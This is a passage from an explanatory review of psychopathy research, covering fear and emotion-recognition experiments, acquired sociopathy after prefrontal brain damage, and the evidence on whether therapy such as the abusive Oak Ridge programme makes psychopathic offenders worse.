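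In 1997, Blair and three colleagues tested the theory by measuring the skin conductance of 18 psychopathic and 18 other prisoners as they viewed slides of people in distress, threatening things and neutral things. The psychopathic men responded less than the others to the people in distress, as the theory predicts. The two groups did not differ in their responses to the threatening slides. This counts only weakly against the low-fear hypothesis, because with 18 people in each group the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (d = 0.5). Blair later widened his theory to include learning from threats to oneself, and proposed that the fault lay in the amygdala.

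### Recognising fear in a face

Blair's prisoners only had to look, whereas other researchers asked people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face. Failure at this task would count against the claim that psychopathic people fully understand others. In 2008, Abigail Marsh and Blair pooled 20 such studies of antisocial groups and found that these groups had particular trouble recognising fear. Everyone finds fearful faces hard to recognise, but that did not fully explain the result. Many of the participants were antisocial people rather than people assessed as psychopathic, which weakens what at first looked like confirmation of a fault in the brain's handling of fear.

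Four years later Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled 26 studies of psychopathy itself, with 1,376 participants, and included voices as well as faces. They found deficits for several emotions, not only fear and sadness, in both children and adults. A general deficit is harder to reconcile with a special alarm for distress, since a smile would not set off such an alarm. It also suggests that psychopathic people's understanding is somewhat impaired, because they are more likely than others to misread the same face.

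Neither review has settled the matter. In the offender sample of *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, callous traits were associated with poorer recognition of fear but of no other emotion, the same pattern Marsh and Blair found. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compares the reaction times of 21 psychopathic offenders and 43 others to fearful and neutral faces. The data were between five and six times more likely if psychopathic offenders have no special difficulty with fear than if they do, which is moderate evidence that the difficulty is absent, rather than just a failure to detect one. However, the study measured how quickly people reacted to faces, which is a different skill from naming their expressions.

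One possible cause of poor recognition is that psychopathic people look too little at the eyes, whose widening is the main sign of fear. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* reports that men in the community with stronger primary psychopathic traits, such as coldness and manipulativeness, looked less at the eyes relative to the mouth, although they named the emotions as accurately as other men. Mark Dadds and colleagues in Australia had found in 2006 that boys with callous-unemotional traits were poor at recognising fear, and that the problem disappeared when the experimenters told them to look at the eyes. These boys were able to read fear but did not habitually look at the eyes.

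Pupils widen when something arouses or alarms us, so measuring them is another way to test emotional responses. In a 2019 study of offenders, Burley, Gray and Robert Snowden found that psychopathic men's pupils widened less than other men's at negative images but normally at positive ones, such as puppies or happy couples. This supports a deficit limited to threat and distress rather than Dawel's general deficit. Pupil studies of community samples have found no link with psychopathic traits. The effect may appear only at extreme scores, or the offender result may not replicate.

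### Fear when attention is elsewhere

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that Lykken and his successors had mistaken a problem of attention for a problem of emotion. Under his response modulation hypothesis, psychopathic people who are pursuing a goal fail to take in information unrelated to it, including warnings, but would be as frightened as anyone if they noticed the danger.

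In 1986 Newman and David Kosson gave prisoners a task in which they learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to. When some responses won money and others lost it, psychopathic prisoners responded to too many of the losing numbers. When the task involved only losses, they did as well as the other prisoners. Insensitivity to punishment should have made them do badly at both. In a card game the following year, the chance of winning fell steadily, and psychopathic prisoners kept playing long after they should have stopped. When the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card, with a record of their results in front of them, the psychopathic prisoners stopped at about the same point as the rest.

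The most direct test came in 2010, when Newman and colleagues showed 125 prisoners a series of letters in two colours, one of which warned that a shock might follow, and measured how hard they blinked at sudden noises. When the men had to report the colour, they were attending to the threat, and the psychopathic prisoners blinked as hard as the others. The psychopathic men showed the weak response that Lykken's theory predicts only when they had to report something else about the letter, such as whether it was a capital, so that the warning was visible but irrelevant to the task. Lykken's psychopathic inmates were in a similar position, since they were concentrating on the route through the maze.

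This seriously challenges the idea that psychopathic people cannot feel fear, though the evidence as a whole is less striking than the experiment. In 2015, Sarah Smith and Scott Lilienfeld pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found an average correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and the attention problems that Newman's account predicts, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. They also found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

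Results are sometimes mixed even within a single paper. Arnett and Smith (1997) tested Newman's account against its rivals in two studies of low-anxiety psychopathic offenders. Heart rate and response speed in the first study favoured either poor response modulation or an unusually strong drive for reward, and the second study did not clearly support any of the theories. In a thesis at Simon Fraser University, Carolan found that people with psychopathic traits picked out emotional faces normally but held them less strongly in working memory, the short-term store that keeps information available for use. This suggests that the problem arises after attention has selected the faces.

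Patrick's 1993 prisoners also had no competing task, since they only had to look at the slides. Newman's supporters can answer that a complicated picture may itself take up all of a psychopathic man's attention, which would weaken his blink at the noise. The timing of the noise could show whether that is right, because attention to a new picture is greatest in the first second, while the emotional effect on the blink builds up later.

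### Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

In a 2016 review, Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil argued that researchers had been using "fear" to mean both detecting and responding to a threat and the conscious experience of being afraid. The first is largely automatic and shows in skin responses, blinking and the direction of attention. A driver who brakes for a child may feel frightened only after the car has stopped, and a passenger on a safe aeroplane may be frightened because he is convinced he is about to die, although there is no threat to detect.

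They pooled the two kinds of evidence separately. Psychopathy correlated 0.21 with impaired processing of threats, but only 0.097 with reduced experience of fear, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. A psychopathic person may therefore be slow to react to danger and still be capable of feeling afraid. The measurement of experience is the weak point, because it relies largely on what people say about their feelings, and the speech experiment suggests that psychopathic people's reports of their own reactions may be unreliable. The non-significant result also doesn't show that their fear is normal, since it is compatible with a small reduction.

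Brain imaging gives the distinction some independent support. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes a pooled analysis of 91 scanning studies in which the amygdala was the most active region when people perceived fear, but was not especially active when they felt it.

Some psychopathic people may even enjoy being frightened. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* links the traits to approaching frightening things and enjoying them. If that is right, people can be weakly inclined to avoid danger without a lack of fear or misdirected attention.

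The two explanations may each be true of different people. Snowden, Mitchell and Ojo (2022), in *Spatial Attention to Emotional Images and Psychopathic Personality Traits*, measured how strongly a threatening image pulls attention towards its side of a screen. The pull was weaker in people high in meanness and stronger in people high in disinhibition, so a single psychopathy score would have hidden both effects. But the task was unreliable, giving the same person inconsistent scores.

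Soong, Booij and colleagues (2026) at Erasmus University Rotterdam went further by varying the timing of the noise in *Emotional and attentional anomalies underlying triarchic psychopathic traits*. They showed adults from the community negative, positive and neutral pictures and sounded a noise 50, 700 or 4,500 milliseconds after each picture appeared. The usual versions of Patrick's experiment sound the noise only after the first second, when the early competition for attention has ended. Soong's group measured blinks with a smartphone camera and used scalp electrodes to record the P3a, a brain response that grows when something captures a person's attention.

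Bolder men had larger P3a responses to the negative pictures, which Soong and colleagues interpret as an exaggerated bottleneck of attention. Meaner participants blinked less hard during negative pictures, but only at 4,500 milliseconds. They also found the pictures less arousing and scored lower on empathy. Disinhibition made no detectable difference. On this evidence, Newman's account fits boldness, and the older emotional account fits meanness, the trait that goes with caring less about other people.

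The paper describes 115 participants, but Space Daily's *Psychopathy may be two different things, not one* (2026) reports that between 110 and 112 remained in each analysis and that most were students aged 18 to 33. A sample of that size has only about a 56% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and less in the men alone. Three traits, three timings and three kinds of picture also give 27 possible results for the blink alone, and one or two of these are likely to look significant by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. Petrova (2026), in *Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior*, adds that none of the pictures showed an extreme, direct threat, and that participants may have started to expect the noise after several trials. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people who score 30 on the PCL-R, the group Lykken, Hare and Newman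 were trying to explain.

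## Social conduct lost after brain damage, 1985 to the present

When a person lives responsibly until middle age and recklessly after a brain operation, researchers can compare him with his earlier self. This is a better comparison than the experiments on prisoners allow, because nobody can know how the prisoners would have turned out with different brains. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described such a man, whom they called EVR. He was the comptroller of a home-building firm, a married father of two and a leader in his community. At 35, surgery for a tumour under his frontal lobes left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides.

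Afterwards EVR did as well as or better than most people on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. But he lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, divorced, soon took up with a disreputable partner, divorced again and had to move in with his parents. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition acquired sociopathy, a term researchers now use for callous or irresponsible conduct that begins after brain damage in a previously ordinary person. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) traces the comparison with psychopathy to 1975, when Blumer and Benson described similar patients and coined the word "pseudopsychopathy".

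Accounts of this condition usually start with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his head, and his friends reportedly found him "no longer Gage". The evidence is poor, because his doctor published the main description of the change 20 years after the accident, no one ever tested Gage, and later writers embellished the story. Gage later drove a stagecoach in Chile for several years, which an entirely irresponsible man could hardly have done. According to Scientific American, his personality changed a great deal, but he did not become a sociopath.

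### Right answers on paper

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of ways to resolve awkward situations, such as a husband having broken his wife's favourite flowerpot, and to predict what might happen after a bank teller handed a customer too much money. They also interviewed him about moral dilemmas. EVR did as well as healthy people or better. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls that EVR, who appears there as "Elliot", listed many workable solutions and then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

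EVR is the clearest case on record of social knowledge surviving while conduct fails. He is a less clear case of understanding other people without caring about them, because most of the harm he did was to himself. In the tests, he also had only to list options or explain a judgement, not to choose an option and carry it out or notice a problem for himself.

EVR may also be unusual. Schneider and Koenigs describe a later group study in which patients with vmPFC damage came up with fewer workable answers than the comparison groups when asked how to deal with problems such as an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they could not pay. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 such patients were worse than 23 healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. A typical patient probably has some gaps in social understanding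 as well as trouble acting on it.

In 1990 Damasio's group measured these patients' skin conductance while showing them pictures of mutilation, social disasters and nudity. Most people sweat slightly at such pictures. The patients did not when they simply looked, but their skin responses were normal when they were asked to describe the pictures. Newman's psychopathic prisoners likewise blinked normally at a threat only when their task made them attend to it, so in both groups the reaction is possible but not automatic.

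### Somatic markers and a game of cards

Damasio's explanation is the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis. Suppose a man lends money to a plausible stranger and loses it. He feels sick when he finds out, and his brain links the feeling to that kind of deal. When another plausible stranger asks for a loan, the vmPFC helps revive a faint version of the feeling, and the man rejects the idea before working through the arguments. Without such signals, EVR could list the risks of a business partner, but no option would feel worse than any other. Damasio and his colleagues suggested that psychopathy might be the same fault present from early in life.

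Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. These are the payoffs for the first ten cards in each deck:

| Deck | Winnings | Losses | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
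| A | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | 10 × $50 = $500 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | 10 × $50 = $500 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players try all four decks and gradually settle on C and D. They also begin to sweat before reaching for A or B. Patients with vmPFC damage keep drawing from A and B and do not sweat beforehand. In a 1997 version, the experimenters stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they had worked out. Three of the six patients could eventually say which decks were bad, but they kept choosing from those decks.

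Critics have found several weaknesses in the task. Damasio's group believed that bodily signals guided healthy players before they consciously knew which decks were better. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that those who chose well usually did know, so players may not need an unconscious signal to choose well. When other experimenters gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing them. The sweating may therefore show only that a player expects a large win or loss.

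The order of the cards matters too. Deck B's first loss comes on the ninth card, so a player is $800 up after eight cards, compared with $400 from deck D. He learns to like the bad deck and then has to change his mind. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with vmPFC damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, rather than being insensitive to future consequences.

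Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, can also impair performance on the task. Schneider and Koenigs still see a special role for the vmPFC, because a study of 344 patients with brain damage linked poor scores most strongly to that region. This is a reasonable defence of using the task to test for vmPFC damage, but it doesn't establish that the patients lack bodily signals, or that the task measures what went wrong in their marriages and jobs.

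### Damage in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation. In 1999 Damasio's group reported on two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage in early childhood. A woman of 20 had been run over by a car at 15 months, and a man of 23 had had a tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and came from stable homes with siblings who behaved normally.

The woman stole from her family, shoplifted, lied constantly, was violent and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man lied, stole, ran up debts, sometimes assaulted people and ignored his child. Neither showed guilt. Like the adult patients, they kept choosing from the bad decks in the gambling task and did not sweat beforehand, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally.

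Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems on paper. They approached dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, and could think of few ways to settle a quarrel. The researchers suspected that they had never acquired the social knowledge that patients injured as adults retain. They also behaved worse than those patients. The researchers had studied more than 25 people injured as adults and found that they rarely stole or attacked anyone, and that their conduct more often hurt themselves than others.

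The two patients whose lives most resembled a psychopath's were the ones whose moral reasoning was impaired, which complicates the use of acquired sociopathy as a model of psychopathy with moral knowledge intact. But there are only two cases, and researchers may notice such people because they behave badly, while others with the same damage live quietly. The man's damage was also confined to the right side and extended well beyond the vmPFC.

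### JS and other people's anger

A man known as JS became more violent than EVR. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, describe him as a 56-year-old electrical engineer who had been quiet and withdrawn, and never aggressive. After a head injury in 1996 he hit nurses, threw furniture and once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He expressed no regret and blamed the nurses for being too slow. Scans showed damage to the underside of both frontal lobes and probably to the left amygdala.

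Blair and Cipolotti gave JS a long series of tests over one week and compared him with five psychopathic and five other inmates of Wormwood Scrubs prison in London. The table gives average scores for the inmates.

| Test | Maximum | JS | Psychopathic inmates | Other inmates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding why story characters act as they do | 24 | 24 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Recognising that a character would feel sad | 14 | 12 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
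| Recognising that a character would feel afraid | 9 | 1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Recognising that a character would feel angry | 10 | 0 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Recognising that a character would feel embarrassed | 20 | 0 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Cards played in a game that gets steadily worse | 100 | 15 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

JS could work out what people believed and intended, but when events in a story would have made a character angry or embarrassed, he thought the character would feel nothing or be confused. He was also poor at recognising anger and disgust in faces. In stories about behaviour that would annoy onlookers, he identified only one of 11 offences, though he knew the formal rules about what is forbidden. Blair and Cipolotti concluded that JS no longer expected other people to get angry, an expectation that normally restrains people's behaviour.

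JS understood other people's thoughts but not their anger, fear or embarrassment. His case shows that the two kinds of understanding can separate within one person, which the two-group comparisons cannot show. It does not show understanding without concern, because for these feelings he lacked the understanding too. He also did well on the gambling task, drawing 76 of his 100 cards from the good decks, so a failure of somatic markers, as the task measures them, cannot explain his behaviour. The psychopathic inmates did about as well on the task as the other inmates.

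### Killing one person to save several

Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) tested moral judgement itself in six people who had acquired vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain in adulthood. They compared these patients' answers to invented dilemmas with those of healthy people and of patients whose damage lay elsewhere. In some dilemmas, saving more lives required harming someone directly, for example by pushing a heavy man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it killing five others. The vmPFC patients were considerably more likely to approve of such harm.

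The patients still condemned selfish harm, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, as everyone else did. They also answered as others did when the harm was indirect. The usual explanation is that most people feel horror at the thought of pushing the man, which competes with their count of the lives saved, while patients who don't feel the horror decide by the count alone. In support of this, other researchers found that such patients have weaker bodily reactions before they make hypothetical choices to harm someone.

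The same patients were less calculating when money was at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money would accept any offer. Patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers more often than other people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats this as evidence against a simple explanation based on weak emotion, and notes that the game had real consequences, whereas the dilemmas only asked what someone ought to do.

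Other evidence also gives reason to doubt that these patients feel less emotion in general. Schneider and Koenigs cite one experiment in which patients reported less regret than other people after losing a gamble, and another in which their regret was normal. The difference may come from how far the damage spread towards the outer side of the frontal lobes. In a further study, patients reported normal reactions when experimenters tried to change their mood, and more negative feelings overall.

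Young and several of the same colleagues reported in 2010 that patients with vmPFC damage were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm, such as an attempted poisoning. They seemed to give more weight to the outcome than to the intention. The patients therefore keep most of their moral knowledge, but not all of it. Philosophers have cited these patients in arguments about whether a moral judgement must bring some motivation with it, but the patients are weaker evidence if their judgements have also changed.

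### Where the comparison with psychopathy fails

Psychopathic people often use aggression as a means to an end, such as getting money. JS never did, according to Blair and Cipolotti. He lashed out when someone interrupted his routine, or occasionally amused himself at another patient's expense. The two people with damage in infancy were also impulsive, and their attempts to hide what they had done were very easy to see through. None of these patients could have kept up a fraud like the swindler's for six weeks, because it takes planning and a sense of when the widow is becoming suspicious.

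Eslinger and Damasio also saw a difference in history. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* quotes them as saying that people with developmental psychopathy "never learn socially acceptable patterns of behavior", whereas EVR had followed such patterns for most of his life. The article also lists cases of acquired sociopathy after damage to areas outside the vmPFC, including the hypothalamus and the front of the temporal lobes, so the syndrome does not point to a single place in the brain where psychopathy might originate.

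Researchers at the University of Iowa later measured psychopathic traits with questionnaires filled in by patients with vmPFC damage and by people who knew them well. Fearlessness was the only trait on which the patients scored significantly higher than healthy people. Small samples can hide moderate differences, but a close match with psychopathy should have shown up, particularly in the answers from people who knew the patients, which do not depend on the patients' insight.

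Simone Shamay-Tsoory of the University of Haifa puts more weight on the similarities. In a university announcement published by Medical Xpress as *A psychopath lacks empathy just like a person with frontal head injury* (2011), she said that people with psychopathic symptoms behave as though they had frontal brain damage and might benefit from similar treatment. But two groups can fail the same empathy test for different reasons. Scanning the brains of psychopathic people is a more direct way to look for a shared fault.

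### Choosing to empathise

A patient may fail to respond to others because he cannot tell what they feel or because he does not bother to find out. Scheffer and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. In the task about other people's reactions to pictures, the patients chose empathy about as often as healthy volunteers. Another version was about sharing feelings. Participants picked one of two decks and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. Depending on the deck, they were instructed either to concentrate on what the child felt or to describe the child's appearance.

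The 13 patients chose the child's feelings on 47% of trials, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for healthy volunteers. Healthy volunteers said thinking about feelings took more effort than describing appearances, but the patients reported little difference. Based on the spreads in the paper, the patients' true rate could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points below the healthy volunteers' rate to 28 above it. The patients are therefore unlikely to have a strong aversion to sharing feelings, at least in this setting.

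Scheffer and colleagues contrast this with psychopathy, in which people seem able to empathise but do not do it spontaneously. Patients with vmPFC damage may be willing to empathise but bad at it. If so, the two groups could treat people equally badly for opposite reasons. But the researchers did not test how accurately these 13 patients could read other people, and relied instead on earlier studies of other patients. Seven of the 13 had damage on only one side of the brain, whereas EVR had damage on both.

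The same team tested people with damage to the amygdala, the structure that Blair blamed for psychopathic people's weak response to distress. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 20 such patients chose the feelings deck on 43% of trials, compared with 39% for patients with other brain damage and 52% for healthy volunteers. The differences were not statistically significant. The result does not refute Blair's theory, which concerns an automatic reaction to distress rather than a decision to think about it.

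Picking a deck also costs participants nothing, whereas an earlier experiment used offers of money. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018) had participants overhear someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing the ultimatum game. Comparison participants offered more money to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not. The patients may not have recognised the suffering, or they may have recognised it without wanting to help, and their offers don't show which.

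## The claim that therapy makes psychopathy worse, 1992 to the present

If psychopathic people can empathise but seldom do, therapy might teach them to do it more often, though few clinicians thought it would. In 1946 Karpman called the typical psychopath "a virtually incurable case" who needed indefinite confinement. From the mid-1960s, doctors at a maximum-security hospital in Ontario tried to show otherwise with a programme meant to teach violent men empathy and responsibility for one another. Researchers later found that its psychopathic patients had committed more violence than similar men, most of whom had gone to prison instead.

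### The Social Therapy Unit at Oak Ridge

The Social Therapy Unit at Oak Ridge, a division of the mental hospital in Penetanguishene, held men with schizophrenia alongside men whom the staff called psychopaths. The psychiatrist Elliott Barker, who joined in 1965, started from the therapeutic community, a British idea in which patients share decisions and help to treat each other. He added many ideas of his own. The fullest account comes from a lawsuit by 28 former patients, *Barker v. Barker*, in which the trial judge, Morgan (2020), had 38 witnesses and about 120,000 pages of documents to draw on.

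Barker's drug programme was supposed to break down patients' mental defences. In one version, patients were injected twice a day for four days with a stimulant and scopolamine, which causes delirium. They hallucinated, became paranoid and hardly slept. Barker noted that some were more anxious for up to two months afterwards. He added LSD in 1967.

In the Total Encounter Capsule, groups of naked men spent up to eleven days in a windowless eight-by-ten-foot room with the lights always on. They drank liquid food through straws in the wall. Many were drugged or strapped to one another, and the staff often put men with schizophrenia in with men they considered psychopaths.

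A third programme was for patients who broke the rules or would not take part. It began with several days alone in a bare cell. The patient then sat on a stone floor with his legs straight out, in sessions of about four hours, and could move only four times, with permission. To get out he needed fourteen perfect days in a row, and a day with even a slip of the tongue did not count.

Patients ran most of the treatment. The unit had three nurses for 150 patients, and patient committees recommended drugs and punishments for other patients. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who directed the unit for a time, agreed in court that the patient "teachers" were psychopaths nine times out of ten.

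Patients signed consent forms for the drugs and the Capsule. But Gary Maier, who ran the unit after Barker, called the programmes the "principal door to freedom", and admitted that he and his colleagues had believed they could treat patients whether or not they agreed. Morgan concluded that consent to the drugs and the Capsule fell well below the ethical standards of both the time and today. One patient, Reginald Barker, praised the LSD sessions in a 1976 letter to a newspaper, but later told the court that for him LSD was "a cure to get me out of the hospital".

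Outsiders were impressed all the same. Thornton and Blud quote a Canadian government report on Oak Ridge: "Here psychopaths are treated with success."

### The 1992 follow-up

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, checked that claim against police and hospital records. They identified 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme. They matched most of them with untreated men of similar age and criminal history who had committed a similar index offence, meaning the one that led to their detention. Nearly all the untreated men had served prison sentences. The researchers scored everyone on the PCL-R from old files, counted 25 or more as psychopathic, and followed the men for an average of just over ten years. Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among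 Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the proportions who went on to commit a violent offence:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 55% | 77% |
| Other men | 39% | 22% |

Psychopathic men who went through the programme were more violent afterwards than those who did not, while the other men were less violent if they had gone through it. The psychopathic men's rates of reoffending of any kind were similar, at 90% without treatment and 87% with it.

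Rice and Harris suggested that all the patients had learned to notice other people's feelings, take their perspective and talk about emotions, but that the psychopathic patients used these skills to manipulate and exploit people, while the ordinary patients used them to get on with people. Hare gave the idea a wide audience in 1993, when he wrote that most therapy gives psychopaths new excuses and "new insights into human vulnerability".

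This explanation assumes that psychopathic men understand others well enough to learn more about them in therapy, and that this learning does not change their lack of concern. It fits the strong form of the claim less well than it first appears to. If therapy made these men better manipulators by teaching them about other people, they could not already have understood others as well as anyone does. The researchers had no tests of the men's understanding from before or after the programme, so the explanation was a guess about what caused the crime figures.

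The crime figures don't obviously support the idea that therapy taught psychopathic men to handle people better, either. If it had, they should have turned to fraud more readily than to assault, and they might also have been better at avoiding arrest. But the treated psychopathic men were more likely than the untreated ones to commit violence, and about as likely to reoffend overall.

### How much the comparison can show

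No one assigned the men to hospital or prison at random. Matching them on age, criminal record and offence did not account for many other differences, including mental illness, which was the reason many of them were in hospital. The raters also scored the men only from files, which makes the scores for traits such as lack of remorse especially doubtful.

Chance also makes the size of the effect uncertain. If each psychopathic group had about 50 men, the true gap in violent reoffending could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 40 percentage points, so the effect would probably still be harmful but possibly small.

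Psychopathic patients in the unit were sent to the disciplinary programme and put in seclusion more often than other patients, and both predicted later offending. According to Skeem and colleagues, nobody seems to have tested whether treatment still looked harmful after allowing for this. The psychopathic men may therefore have had more punishment and less therapy than the others. Many of them also had years of practice at controlling drugged or restrained men, which is poor preparation for release and could increase violence without improving anyone's insight.

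In 2017 an Ontario judge called the programme mental and physical torture, according to Rochon Genova, the patients' law firm. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to trial. In 2020 the trial judge, Morgan, found that the doctors and the province had committed assault and battery and had breached their fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the patients who depended on them. He described the unit as a hybrid of treatment and research rather than mere abuse, but called the treatment "unproven and ultimately ineffective".

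Law Times' *Mixed findings in trial, but overall decision was in favour of plaintiffs* reports that in 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld the findings of breach of duty for all but one patient and of battery for nine patients, but reversed the findings of assault. Awards ran up to $2.7 million. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (*His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker*, 2023).

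The 1992 result may therefore accurately describe how Oak Ridge affected psychopathic men, but it is very weak evidence about how ordinary therapy would affect them. Rice and her colleagues themselves said that the programme was the wrong one for psychopathy.

### Other signs of harm

Oak Ridge mattered more because other evidence pointed the same way. *Treating Criminal Psychopaths in a Therapeutic Community Program* (Ogloff, Wong and Greenwood, 1990) found that psychopathic men at a more conventional therapeutic community in Saskatoon were less motivated and improved less. They also stayed for an average of 104 days, compared with 242 for men with low psychopathy scores. The study had no untreated group.

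In 2000 Hare and three colleagues reported on 278 men in English prisons. Psychopathy as a whole made no difference to how treatment affected reconviction. But among men who scored high on Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective items, 86% of those who took short courses in anger management and social skills were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59% of those who did not. Classes in education and job skills had a similar effect, though they seem unlikely to teach men to exploit people, as Hare's theory would require. The cause is more likely to be something about who signed up.

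The most suggestive finding came from a study of 283 sex offenders in Kingston, Ontario. Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree (1999) found that men who had high PCL-R scores and behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to reoffend seriously as the other men. In 2005 Barbaree followed the same men for longer, using more complete records, and no longer found the pattern. The 1999 result had made it easy to conclude that the high scorers who behaved well had charmed their therapists.

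### Programmes that reduce violence

Randall Salekin (2002) pooled more than 40 studies and found an average success rate of 62% for treated psychopathic people, compared with 20% for untreated ones. Therapeutic communities had the lowest success rate of any treatment, 25%. The figures are too good to take at face value. Some of the studies counted juvenile delinquents as psychopaths, and Rice and Harris objected that many of the reported successes were based on therapists' own impressions of their patients, which a manipulative patient would be good at shaping.

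D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy (2004) asked the narrower question of whether treatment makes people with high PCL-R scores worse. Answering it requires four groups, high and low scorers with and without treatment, and few of the 24 studies they found had a design close to this. They concluded that neither harm nor benefit had been proven. In a handout for clinicians, Skeem (2007) rated the conceptual basis for pessimism about treatment as strong and the empirical basis as weak.

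Her own study with Monahan and Mulvey covered 871 psychiatric patients in the community, 72 of them psychopathic and another 195 possibly so. Patients with psychopathic traits seemed to benefit from ordinary outpatient care as much as others did. Among patients with these traits, those who had at least seven sessions in ten weeks were about a third as likely to be violent in the following ten weeks as those who had fewer. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients who got more treatment and those who got less, but people who keep appointments may be less violent for unmeasured reasons.

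The most encouraging results come from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which takes boys too violent for ordinary juvenile institutions. Michael Caldwell, a psychologist there, and his colleagues think that punishment and defiance feed each other until a boy has nothing left to lose. Staff therefore respond to aggression with more contact, and good behaviour one day earns privileges the next. In 2006 they compared 141 boys with high scores on the youth version of the checklist. Boys treated at Mendota were roughly half as likely to commit a violent offence within two years as those who went back to ordinary institutions. In a related comparison of 248 boys over more than four years, the untreated boys killed 16 people and the treated boys killed nobody. Staff did not assign the boys at random, and statistical adjustment can only partly make up for that. Still, these results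 would be very unlikely if the treatment had made the boys more dangerous.

Stephen Wong and Mark Olver, who worked on violence reduction in Saskatoon, see the interpersonal and affective traits as an obstacle that therapists have to manage, because they make a man lie, charm and fall out with the staff. The treatment itself targets things that predict violence, such as criminal friends, hostile thinking and drug use. In a 2013 study of 152 violent offenders, Olver, Lewis and Wong found that men who changed more on these targets were less often violent after release, even after controlling for psychopathy scores. Men who scored high on the affective facet changed least. An earlier study compared 32 treated psychopathic men with 32 matched controls. About as many in each group were reconvicted of violence, but the treated men received shorter sentences for their later offences.

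On this approach, treatment can succeed completely even if a man remains as callous as he was. He may have learned that violence does him more harm than good. That is most of what matters to his potential victims, but it doesn't show whether he can come to care about them. Devon Polaschek and Jennifer Skeem made a similar distinction in their 2018 review. They thought intensive programmes could reduce reoffending by high scorers, but found little research on whether their psychopathic traits changed.

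Larsen is more confident, saying in the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma* that there is no evidence that psychopathic people cannot be treated successfully or that treatment makes them worse. "No good evidence" would be fairer, since the 1992 study is evidence, though poor.

### Training attention and empathy

According to Joseph Newman's response modulation hypothesis, psychopathic men miss whatever lies outside their current goal. Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman (2015) tested whether practice could reduce this weakness, instead of trying to change conduct directly. Prisoners did computer exercises for an hour a week over six weeks. One set trained them to notice changes in context, such as a new rule or an expression on a face. The other, meant for impulsive, antisocial prisoners who were not psychopathic,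 trained them to control their reactions to emotional distractions. Each group improved when its training matched its supposed problem, including on some tasks it had not practised. This supports Newman's idea that the weakness is one of attention and can change. However, the outcomes were laboratory tasks. Noticing another man's frightened face more quickly gives a prisoner a better chance to care about it, but doesn't show that he does.

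Mark Dadds and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial of emotion-recognition training with 195 children referred for emotional or behavioural problems. The training made no difference to the group as a whole, but among children with marked callous-unemotional traits it improved conduct and affective empathy six months later. According to the Oak Ridge theory, the training should have been most dangerous for these children. However, the benefit appeared only in a subgroup, and subgroup results often fail to replicate.

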